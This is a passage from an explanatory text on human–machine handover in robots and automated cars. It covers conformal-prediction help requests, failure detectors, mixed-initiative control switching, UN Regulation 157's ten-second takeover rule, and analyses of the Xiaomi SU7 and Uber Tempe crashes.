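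2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a calibration set of 400 situations like the ones the robot will meet, and label the correct option in each.
3. For each of these situations, they calculate 1 minus the score of the correct option. A high result means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
4. They sort the 400 results from lowest to highest. For a target of 85 percent, they take the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Call this value *q*.
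5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*. These options are the prediction set.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, so an option needs a score of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

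If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the sorted list. The prediction set contains the correct option whenever the result falls in the first 341 places, and the chance of that is 341/401, or just over 85 percent.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model just makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched from Google's PaLM-2L to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 percent, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67 to 86 percent.

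A task with several steps gets one score, set by the correct step the robot was least confident in. One threshold then covers the entire task, even though what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next.

### What the guarantee covers

The figure of 341/401 is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower success rate. KnowNo therefore uses a stricter threshold, aiming for roughly 89 percent success with 400 examples. This makes it 99 percent likely that, with the calibration set in use, the robot will complete at least 85 percent of new tasks from the same source. The guarantee holds provided that people answer correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out the plan.

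The last two conditions failed in a test with a real robot in an office kitchen. The robot's plans were right 87 percent of the time, above the target of 85 percent, but it completed only 76 percent of the tasks. Without help, it completed far fewer, 51 percent.

The guarantee also applies only to the average success rate across instructions. If four-fifths of instructions are routine and the robot gets 95 percent of them right, it can get only 45 percent of the rest right and still reach 85 percent overall. The rest might be the dangerous ones, such as instructions about microwaves. The method counts a fire and a misplaced apple as one error each, so a designer who wants to treat them differently has to calibrate dangerous tasks separately or set a much higher target for all tasks.

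The argument about ranks no longer holds if conditions change. For example, a robot calibrated in one kitchen might move to another where people use different names for things, and the model might be confidently wrong more often than it was in the calibration set. The robot would then act without asking for help, and KnowNo has no check to detect the change.

The experiments also assumed that people answered faithfully. If the robot asks in 67 percent of cases and people choose wrongly in a tenth of those, the share of correct plans could fall from 87 to about 80 percent, below the target. A helper who can't see the kitchen and chooses from a short text list might be blamed for damage they couldn't foresee. KnowNo also has no rule for how long to wait for an answer, the problem Friday's designers spent most of their effort on.

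The robot may ask for help often even when the system works as intended. In a task sorting toy food on a table, with a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot completed 74 percent of trials but asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials. If the model's scores are accurate, KnowNo minimises the average number of options in the prediction set, which is not the same as minimising the number of questions. Someone who must answer a question in nearly every trial might prefer to sort the food themselves.

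### Robots without a list of options

KnowNo could compare written options because a separate controller moved the robot. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements, so there is no short list of plans to score. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, found that most of these systems have no way to detect or respond to failures.

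Trained robots need a way to ask for help because they are much less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 80 to 90 percent on tasks the robots were trained on and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

The probability that a model gives to its own output, the most obvious measure of its confidence, is a poor predictor of failure here. *SAFE* compared detectors on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means that every failed attempt gets a higher warning score than every successful one. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, measures based on output probabilities scored between 54 and 62, while the SAFE detector, a small extra network, scored 78. The detector was trained on earlier successes and failures to recognise what the numbers in the model's last internal layer look like when a task is going wrong. These patterns are similar across different tasks, so the detector can recognise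 some failures at tasks outside its training.

With a score of 78, in about one out of five pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, the detector rates the successful one as more likely to fail. Whether that is good enough depends on where the designer sets the threshold. SAFE, like KnowNo, uses conformal prediction for this, but its guarantee covers the opposite kind of error. Its designers calibrate the threshold on successful attempts, so they can limit false alarms to, say, 10 percent of successes. The guarantee puts no limit on missed failures, and a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. Because the calibration uses familiar tasks, even the limit on false alarms may not hold on unfamiliar ones, where the robot fails most.

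Examples of robot failures are also hard to collect, because someone has to let a robot damage things. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) identifies the shortage of varied failure data as a severe limit on how well failure detectors generalise. The researchers create artificial failures by altering recordings of successful attempts.

The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm when it finds either of two warning signs. The first is that the model's internal numbers are far from those produced by its training data. The second comes from comparing the robot's plans. These robots plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans keep disagreeing about where the gripper should be, the robot is probably failing.

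The researchers tested the failure detector on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per task for each of two models, X-VLA and π0.5. Its score combined the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures it caught, where 1 is perfect. With X-VLA, the detector scored 1.00 on a kitchen task and 0.93 on a task with cups, but with π0.5 it scored only 0.63 on the same cups task. A detector that works for one robot may therefore be much less useful after the manufacturer updates the robot's model, even if the task stays the same.

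These experiments tested whether the alarm was right, but not whether a person could respond to it in time. In *SAFE*'s examples from a real robot arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. A person could still pick up a dropped wooden block at that point, but it would be too late to save a glass of water.

### When the person and the robot both take control

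In all these designs the robot asks and the person decides. If the robot can also take control without asking, the two may compete for it, as Tessier and Dehais warned. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the University of Oxford saw this happen with a real robot.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a robot with two modes, manual driving by joypad and autonomous navigation. A program called a control switcher constantly compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would recommend. The planner knew the building's map but not about any new obstacles. If the robot stayed well below the recommended speed for long enough, the switcher changed the mode, whether the operator or the robot was driving. It did not do this when the robot was reversing, since the driver was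 probably trying to get out of a tight spot. The operator could also change the mode at any time.

In simulation, sixteen people finished a navigation task in 374 seconds on average when an automatic switcher could also change modes, compared with 418 seconds when only they could. But the same people had done the slower runs seven months earlier, so some of the improvement may have been practice. The switcher also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes in an average run.

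Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021, published version) had 12 people use a real robot to search offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing victims. Runs averaged 9.1 mode changes when only the person could change modes and 15.1 when the switcher could too. The switcher made only 3.4 of the 15.1 changes, so the operators made 11.7, more than they did without the switcher, apparently to take control back.

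The operators had good reasons for taking back control. Some were driving closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others were squeezing past a box that wasn't on the map. The switcher detected only that the robot was making no progress towards the middle of the room, so it handed control to the autonomous navigation, and the operator took it back to finish the manoeuvre. Several participants said the switcher felt intrusive, although many also said they generally trusted it.

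The search took 350 seconds on average with shared initiative and 328 seconds when only the person could change modes. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the conflict slowed people down. Runs took longer when the switcher intervened more often, but Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because it intervened more when people were already struggling.

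The switcher used slow progress as evidence of bad driving. That inference is often wrong in a search, where an operator who stops to read a radiation sign is doing the job. Taking control at that moment overrides a decision that belonged to the operator. If the robot then hits a doorframe while control is passing back and forth, it would be hard to assign responsibility fairly.

One remedy is to give the switcher more information about the person. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) added a webcam that tracked whether the operator was facing the screen, and a program that estimated where the operator was trying to go. If the operator was exploring something, the switcher did not intervene. If the operator had looked away while the robot was moving, the switcher took over.

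In a simulated search with 13 people, conflicts per run fell from 9.9 to 4.8, and collisions from 1.23 to 0.23. The experimenters counted the conflicts themselves, but the participants' own counts fell by a similar amount. Two fairly simple additions made a large improvement, though nearly five conflicts per run is still a lot. Head direction is also a rough guide to attention, since the operators who missed the battery warning in Tessier and Dehais's experiment were looking straight at the screen.

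### Taking over from a human driver

Diffusion-SAFE, a system from Stanford University, reverses the usual handover by taking control from a human driver when it predicts that the car is about to leave the track or hit something. Fan and Kennedy (2025) tested it in a simple racing simulator and on a physical model car.

The system has two parts, an evaluator and a copilot. The evaluator was trained on recordings of ordinary driving, including mistakes. It makes 15 predictions of what the driver will do over the next three seconds and checks each against a map of the track. If more than half of the predictions end in danger, the system takes over. The copilot, which was trained only on good driving, plans a safe route.

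Switching control instantly between the driver and the copilot would be jerky, but averaging their commands, as the simple formula for shared control does, can be worse. If the driver is swerving left around an obstacle and the copilot would swerve right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

Diffusion-SAFE instead mixes the driver's plan with the copilot's. A diffusion model generates a plan by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. During a takeover, the system adds some noise to the driver's predicted plan, and the copilot removes it in a way that steers the plan towards good driving and away from the edges of the track. The new plan stays close to what the driver intended when there is little noise, but the system increases the noise until nothing of the driver's plan remains and the copilot has full control. This takes 0.8 seconds in Fan and Kennedy's illustrated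 example.

In simulation, 93 percent of takeovers succeeded with the gradual method, compared with 89 percent for an instant switch and 76 percent for averaging. The gradual method was much smoother than the instant switch but only slightly safer. On the model car, 87 percent of takeovers succeeded.

Most failures in simulation, where the failure rate was 7 percent, happened because the takeover began too late. On sudden sharp bends, the estimated risk passed one half only after the car was too badly positioned for the copilot to recover. On the real car, where the failure rate was 13 percent, delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in sensing the car's position made this worse.

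With a lower threshold, some takeovers would start earlier. Under Horvitz's rule, a threshold of one half is right only if an unnecessary takeover does as much harm as preventing a crash does good. If the good is nine times the harm, the threshold should be one in ten, and two dangerous predictions out of 15 would be enough to trigger a takeover. But the evaluator repeats its check throughout the drive, so with a threshold that low, the system might repeatedly take control from competent drivers. Fan and Kennedy found similar performance for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and don't report results for much lower ones.

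Their success rate would not reveal this problem, because it counts a takeover as successful if the car stays on the track until the copilot has full control, even if the driver was good and the takeover unnecessary. It also leaves out crashes in which the system never intervened. The 7 and 13 percent are therefore failure rates for takeovers that began, and give little indication of how often the system would take control wrongly or fail to take it when it should.

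### Looking further ahead

Another approach is to predict the need for a handover well before anything goes wrong. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose doing this for cars with automated planning and description logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules about a domain. The planner would simulate the car's next decisions in a simplified model of the road, and the logic would identify dangerous situations in the simulation, such as a lorry with an unsecured load near roadworks. The car could then warn the driver earlier and explain why, or choose a course that avoids the handover.

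The paper describes a design and a plan for a driving-simulator study but reports no results. The idea is sensible because extra time helps the person whatever the robot's confidence is. But it works only if the model includes the hazard, and the box that caused trouble in the Birmingham offices was not on the robot's map.

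## The ten-second handover in automated cars

A car that can drive itself on a motorway but not on other roads must eventually return control to its driver, who may have been reading. Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop because the driver has not responded.

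The regulation came into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It applies to Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away. The original version limited automated driving to 60 km/h. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

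### From the request to the stop

Several kinds of event make the car issue a transition demand:

- A planned event, such as the motorway exit. The car must ask early enough that, if nobody answers, it can stop before it gets there.
- An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
- A failure in the automated system, which also calls for an immediate request.
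- A driver who leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt or appears unable to take over.

To judge whether the driver is able to take over, the car checks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and it needs at least two of these in the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who lost consciousness just after passing the check could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car began to stop, which is almost two kilometres at 130 km/h. That figure assumes the slowest check the rule permits and a stop that begins ten seconds after the demand, the earliest normally allowed. A good camera should detect closed eyes much sooner. The check is also a poor measure of attention, since someone absorbed in a film blinks and moves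 too.

This is what happens if the driver ignores a transition demand at 130 km/h and the car does not slow down in the meantime:

| Seconds after the request | What the car does | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its own screens | 0 |
| 4 at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration | 144 |
| 10 at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 |
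| About 19 | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit | 524 |

The car has to issue a takeover request more than half a kilometre before a motorway exit. Once the car has stopped, it switches off the automated driving system and will not move again without manual input.

After a severe failure, such as failed brakes, a sudden loss of tyre pressure or a broken essential control unit, the car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. A car in this condition might no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to hand control safely to the driver.

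According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. Turning the wheel overrides the system only above a certain force and duration, and the threshold depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention. The driver can slow the car by braking harder than the system does, but this ends automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise it triggers a transition demand, as does using the indicator. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay the handover until the danger has passed, keeping final authority over the car for those few seconds.

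### What a car can know 360 metres ahead

The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. At that speed the car covers 150 metres in 4.2 seconds, less than half of the ten seconds it must give the driver to take over.

The required range of 150 metres is based on the car's own braking distance. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* takes *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, and with the regulation's assumed braking of 5 m/s², that is 130 metres. The other 20 metres give the car about half a second to react. The range is therefore long enough for the car to stop by itself, but far too short for it to detect an obstacle, ask the driver to take over and wait for a response.

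Better sensors would help, but even a range of 300 metres gives only 8.3 seconds of warning. At that distance, a sensor may also detect an object without being able to determine whether it is in the car's lane. Maps and reports from other vehicles can give much more notice if somebody has recorded the hazard.

The regulation requires the car to deal with a pallet lying in the road without the driver's help. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. The ten seconds are for problems that the car can predict, such as an exit, or can handle for a while, such as worsening rain.

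The hard cases are in between, as when a car enters roadworks and loses the lane markings. The car has detected that it cannot continue automated driving for long, but it must keep driving while it requests a handover, then stop safely if nobody responds. It may have to cover more than half a kilometre in the conditions that triggered the request. The rule works only if the car can still drive competently for about 20 seconds after reaching its limits, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this before the car is approved.

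### How long drivers take

Studies usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first steering or braking input, or to when the driver switches the automation off. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover times for different groups and conditions averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and were faster in urgent situations. Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to widen the differences between drivers.

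Many of these experiments confronted people with an emergency, which makes them hurry, so the 2.7-second average can make ten seconds look more generous than it is. In a 2017 paper in *Human Factors*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator who had no urgent reason to take over. Without another task, the drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds, with individual times ranging from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading a magazine, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the range about 3 to 21 seconds.

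Under the regulation's timetable, the car would have stopped before the slowest driver in each condition took over. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the drivers, because nobody had told them to hurry and they did not get the stronger warning that the regulation requires after four seconds. But it shows why a designer can't set the limit from an average, since the slowest drivers may need more than ten seconds.

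A driver can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. In a laboratory study published in 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. Their accuracy improved little after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgments of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving.

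These results measure different things, and none of them gives a single correct time limit. A driver can stay in lane on an empty motorway without knowing the speed of every car, but when changing lanes in heavy traffic, misjudging a car approaching from behind could cause a crash. Ten seconds is probably enough for most drivers to take the wheel and get a rough picture of the traffic, but it is too short to expect them to carry out a difficult manoeuvre immediately.

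Under the regulation, a driver who takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand ends automated driving only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or facing the driving task is enough, so someone who looked up from a magazine a second ago could pass. Because the handover is complete as soon as the driver passes this check, a driver who responds quickly can take over with less understanding of the road than one who uses the full ten seconds.

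In the expected-cost rule, the driver's chance of error, *h*, is high when the car requests a handover and falls over the next half-minute or so. The car should keep driving while *h* falls, as long as its own chance of error stays below *h*. A fixed minimum of ten seconds is a crude version of this rule, and a car that is still driving well could reasonably wait longer before handing over.

### Wider rules and fewer cars

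In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations also cover Level 3, and they come as two texts because countries belong to two treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country must adopt the template through its own process and may decide that it can't.

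The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties until late January 2027 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The new rules separate systems that need a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request, from systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, reports that a system with a fallback user must verify that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* describe rules that rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on monitoring cars in use and on safety cases, which are manufacturers' documented arguments that their systems are safe. This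 could allow handovers that suit the situation better than a universal ten seconds, but it also gives more weight to the manufacturer's own account of how quickly drivers recover.

Manufacturers were withdrawing Level 3 systems while regulators were widening the rules. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in early 2026 that only BMW's 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz's S-Class and EQS offered Level 3. BMW's system cost 6,000 euros and worked only up to 60 km/h. BMW planned to drop it from the revised 7 Series in late April, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes had raised its limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global (2026) expected it to drop the system from both models during the year. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that the Mercedes system had also been the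 only one of its kind for private cars in the United States.

Cars already sold with these systems remain on the road, and development continues. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for trial use on specified roads. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on a later system for speeds up to 81 mph (about 130 km/h).

BMW gave weak demand and limited benefit to customers as its reasons. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) adds that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". The commercial explanation is convincing by itself, because few people will pay 6,000 euros to read in traffic jams. But weak demand and the handover problem are connected. A low speed limit makes a handover much easier, because a car at 60 km/h travels only 167 metres in ten seconds and stopping is less dangerous. The same limit also removes most of what customers would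 be paying for.

### Supervised driving and the Xiaomi crash

BMW and Mercedes are now concentrating on advanced forms of Level 2. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) criticises a UN decision in January 2026 to permit previously restricted features in such cars. In practice, Level 2 gives drivers the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people could not do for long, although it appears to avoid the handover problem by requiring them to be ready all the time.

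Ian Reagan and colleagues followed 20 drivers for a month in a field study published in 2021. Drivers whose cars could keep themselves in lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. Reminders to watch the road do not fully solve this. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 drivers supervised a very reliable car that eventually failed to react to an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it, and an eye-tracking camera would have classified them as attentive. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

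On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. AFP (2025) reported that the three people in the car, all college students, died. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance function that controlled speed and steering but required the driver to supervise. According to Fortune (2025), the function had been on for less than 20 minutes, and the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

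Roadworks had closed the car's lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. Xiaomi released data from the car, which Carscoops and Pandayoo set out second by second:

- At 22:44:24, with the car travelling at about 116 km/h, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down.
- At 22:44:25 the driver took control, steered left and pressed the brake pedal to 31 percent.
- At 22:44:26 the driver steered slightly right and pressed the pedal to 38 percent.
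- Between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 the car hit the barrier. Its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

The driver therefore had between two and four seconds from the warning to the impact, or roughly 60 to 120 metres of road. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the takeover, at the long end of that range. The exact time is uncertain, and every account depends on data from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how people interpreted it.

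The driver's one-second response was faster than almost every average in Zhang's meta-analysis of takeover studies. But in the time left, the driver had to find out what was wrong, choose a direction and brake hard enough, at night and at motorway speed. Regulation No. 157 did not apply to this car, but it would have required a Level 3 car at the same speed to be able to stop for the blocked lane without help.

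The driver bears some of the blame, because supervising the car was the driver's job and someone watching the road might have seen signs of the roadworks well before the system reacted. But the failure was predictable, because the design relied on people to supervise for long periods despite good evidence that many will stop doing it well. A person could perhaps have met the general duty to supervise, but hardly anyone could have met the duty to rescue the car that followed, and the two passengers could do nothing about either.

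A small difference in how the handover is described can also shift the blame. AFP's summary of Xiaomi's statement was that the car "handed control to the driver", which suggests the car gave up, but in the second-by-second account the driver intervened and took control. Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 cars to record each transition demand, its cause and how the driver took over, which would help in such a dispute. But the clock only has to be accurate to within a second, and in this crash a second was between a quarter and a half of the time available.

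The Chinese government reacted within weeks. In April 2025 the industry ministry told manufacturers not to exaggerate in advertisements what their driver-assistance systems could do. The OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reported in July that regulators were finalising stricter safety rules. In September the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for these systems.

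### Who should carry the risk

A German government commission had addressed late handovers eight years earlier. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules in 2017. Rule 17 requires designers to make abrupt emergency handovers to the driver practically unnecessary. Under the same rule, the systems should adapt to how people communicate instead of requiring people to adapt more to them. Rule 19 requires a car in an emergency to reach a safe condition without human help.

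The argument for these rules is about fairness as well as safety. The manufacturer decides when the car hands over control and has years to study how people respond, while the driver has a few seconds to respond and was doing something the manufacturer had said was allowed. The manufacturer is therefore in a much better position to prevent a failed handover. A late handover can also cause a machine's failure to be recorded as human error, because the person was in control at the moment of impact. The fatal 2018 test drive in Tempe, Arizona, led to this dispute over blame.

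The German rule allows the car to warn the driver but requires that safety not depend on the driver's response. This addresses an objection a manufacturer could raise, that banning late requests would lead to deaths because an attentive driver will sometimes prevent a crash that the car can't. Regulation No. 157 follows the same principle for a blocked lane, where the car must be able to stop by itself, but not for severe failures, where the car may be unable to.

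The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the legal role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control the car but isn't driving it. While an authorised car is driving itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company responsible for the system answers to the regulator instead. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and whether the passengers wear seat belts. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

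The immunity generally ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and the car must deal safely with someone who doesn't. This is much fairer than treating the person as the driver throughout. It prevents a company from shifting blame to the person by handing over control one second before a crash, at least if the person doesn't touch the controls.

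Someone who takes the wheel after two seconds gives up the rest of the immunity period and may become responsible for the driving well before understanding the traffic, while someone who does nothing stays immune for longer. The law should not reward people for ignoring a warning, so courts will need to judge a driver's first seconds after a takeover by what a careful driver could have understood in that time.

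### Whether a car that can stop needs a handover

An automated car that can always stop safely seems not to need a driver who is ready to take over. This is true of a car that will leave the motorway at a known exit and can reach a rest area first. It can signal the driver to take over, keep driving for as long as that is safe, and pull over if the driver doesn't respond. The driver then has no duty to take over, and is as safe asleep or ill as awake. Responding to the signal only saves the driver a stop.

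A car that can drive on a motorway may not be able to stop safely at every point along it. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 system may be able to drive without always being able to reach a safe state. Regulation No. 157 calls for the stopping place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances, which may be the car's own lane if it cannot reach the hard shoulder.

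A stationary car in a live lane is dangerous, especially just past a bend, in a tunnel or in fog. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 150 metres to stop, and in thick fog may see the stationary car too late. The people in the approaching car did not agree to take part in the handover. In some places, such as on a level crossing or beside a spreading fire, stopping is the wrong response however well the car does it.

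Stops would also be more common than the word "emergency" suggests. In a hypothetical fleet that makes 10,000 requests a day, if one driver in 50 failed to answer within ten seconds, there would be 200 unplanned stops daily. Even if each stop were quite safe, the total risk could be considerable, and other road users would bear part of it.

Even so, a rushed driver is not a better fallback. If the car has no safe place to stop, it can often slow down and continue to one, which is usually better than stopping where it is or handing over at once. Regulators seem to be moving this way. The standards body SAE proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that cars should aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user.

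Even if the driver has no duty to take over, a Level 3 car that has stopped on a hard shoulder still needs a person to drive it away, and the person in the seat did not respond to ten seconds of alarms. Cars with no driver can stop and wait for advice from a remote helper, but they hold up the traffic around them while they wait.

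## The Tempe crash and who is blamed when control is shared

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. It was the first death involving an automated test vehicle. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

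### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The board used the car's data and video of Vasquez to reconstruct what followed.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
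| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
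| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | The car recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 63 km/h |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

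The sensors detected Herzberg at about 107 metres and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software failed to predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and the typical goal for its class, so it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Each time Herzberg's class changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, which it predicted would stay still or travel along the next lane. The software had to track someone steadily as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross the road outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

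Uber knew about this hazard. Its instructors used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told the board that they met jaywalkers routinely.

The software finally recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automated braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³. If preventing a collision required more than that, the software waited for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

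Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the car had left. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at 56 km/h instead of 63. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, and allowed the braking to build up four times as fast. Under those rules, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h even if it had recognised the danger just as late. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian hit at that speed has about a 10 percent risk of dying, compared with 50 percent at 68 km/h.

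The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between them if they sent different commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

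### A handover without a usable request

Uber's design made Vasquez the main safeguard in an emergency but gave her almost no notice of one. It gave more warning in less urgent situations. When the car was about to leave its mapped area, for example, the system sounded an alert, then another if the operator had not taken over. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

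The alert on Mill Avenue sounded when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.18 seconds later, which is too fast to be a response to a sound. She was probably reacting to what she saw when she looked up.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected the emergency, would also have been too late, because the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. If Vasquez had again taken three seconds to respond, she would have needed the alert about five seconds before impact. At that point the software had been tracking Herzberg for half a second and classified her as harmless.

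The software's inconsistency would have been a better handover trigger. The robot failure detector that Seligmann and colleagues built uses disagreement between successive plans as a warning sign, and Uber's software kept changing its classification of what was in the road. An alert at the second change of class, 4.2 seconds before impact, would have given Vasquez about two seconds to look up and start braking, which might have been just enough. But Uber would first have had to find out how often harmless objects changed class, because operators would soon learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

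### What the board found and how the prosecutions ended

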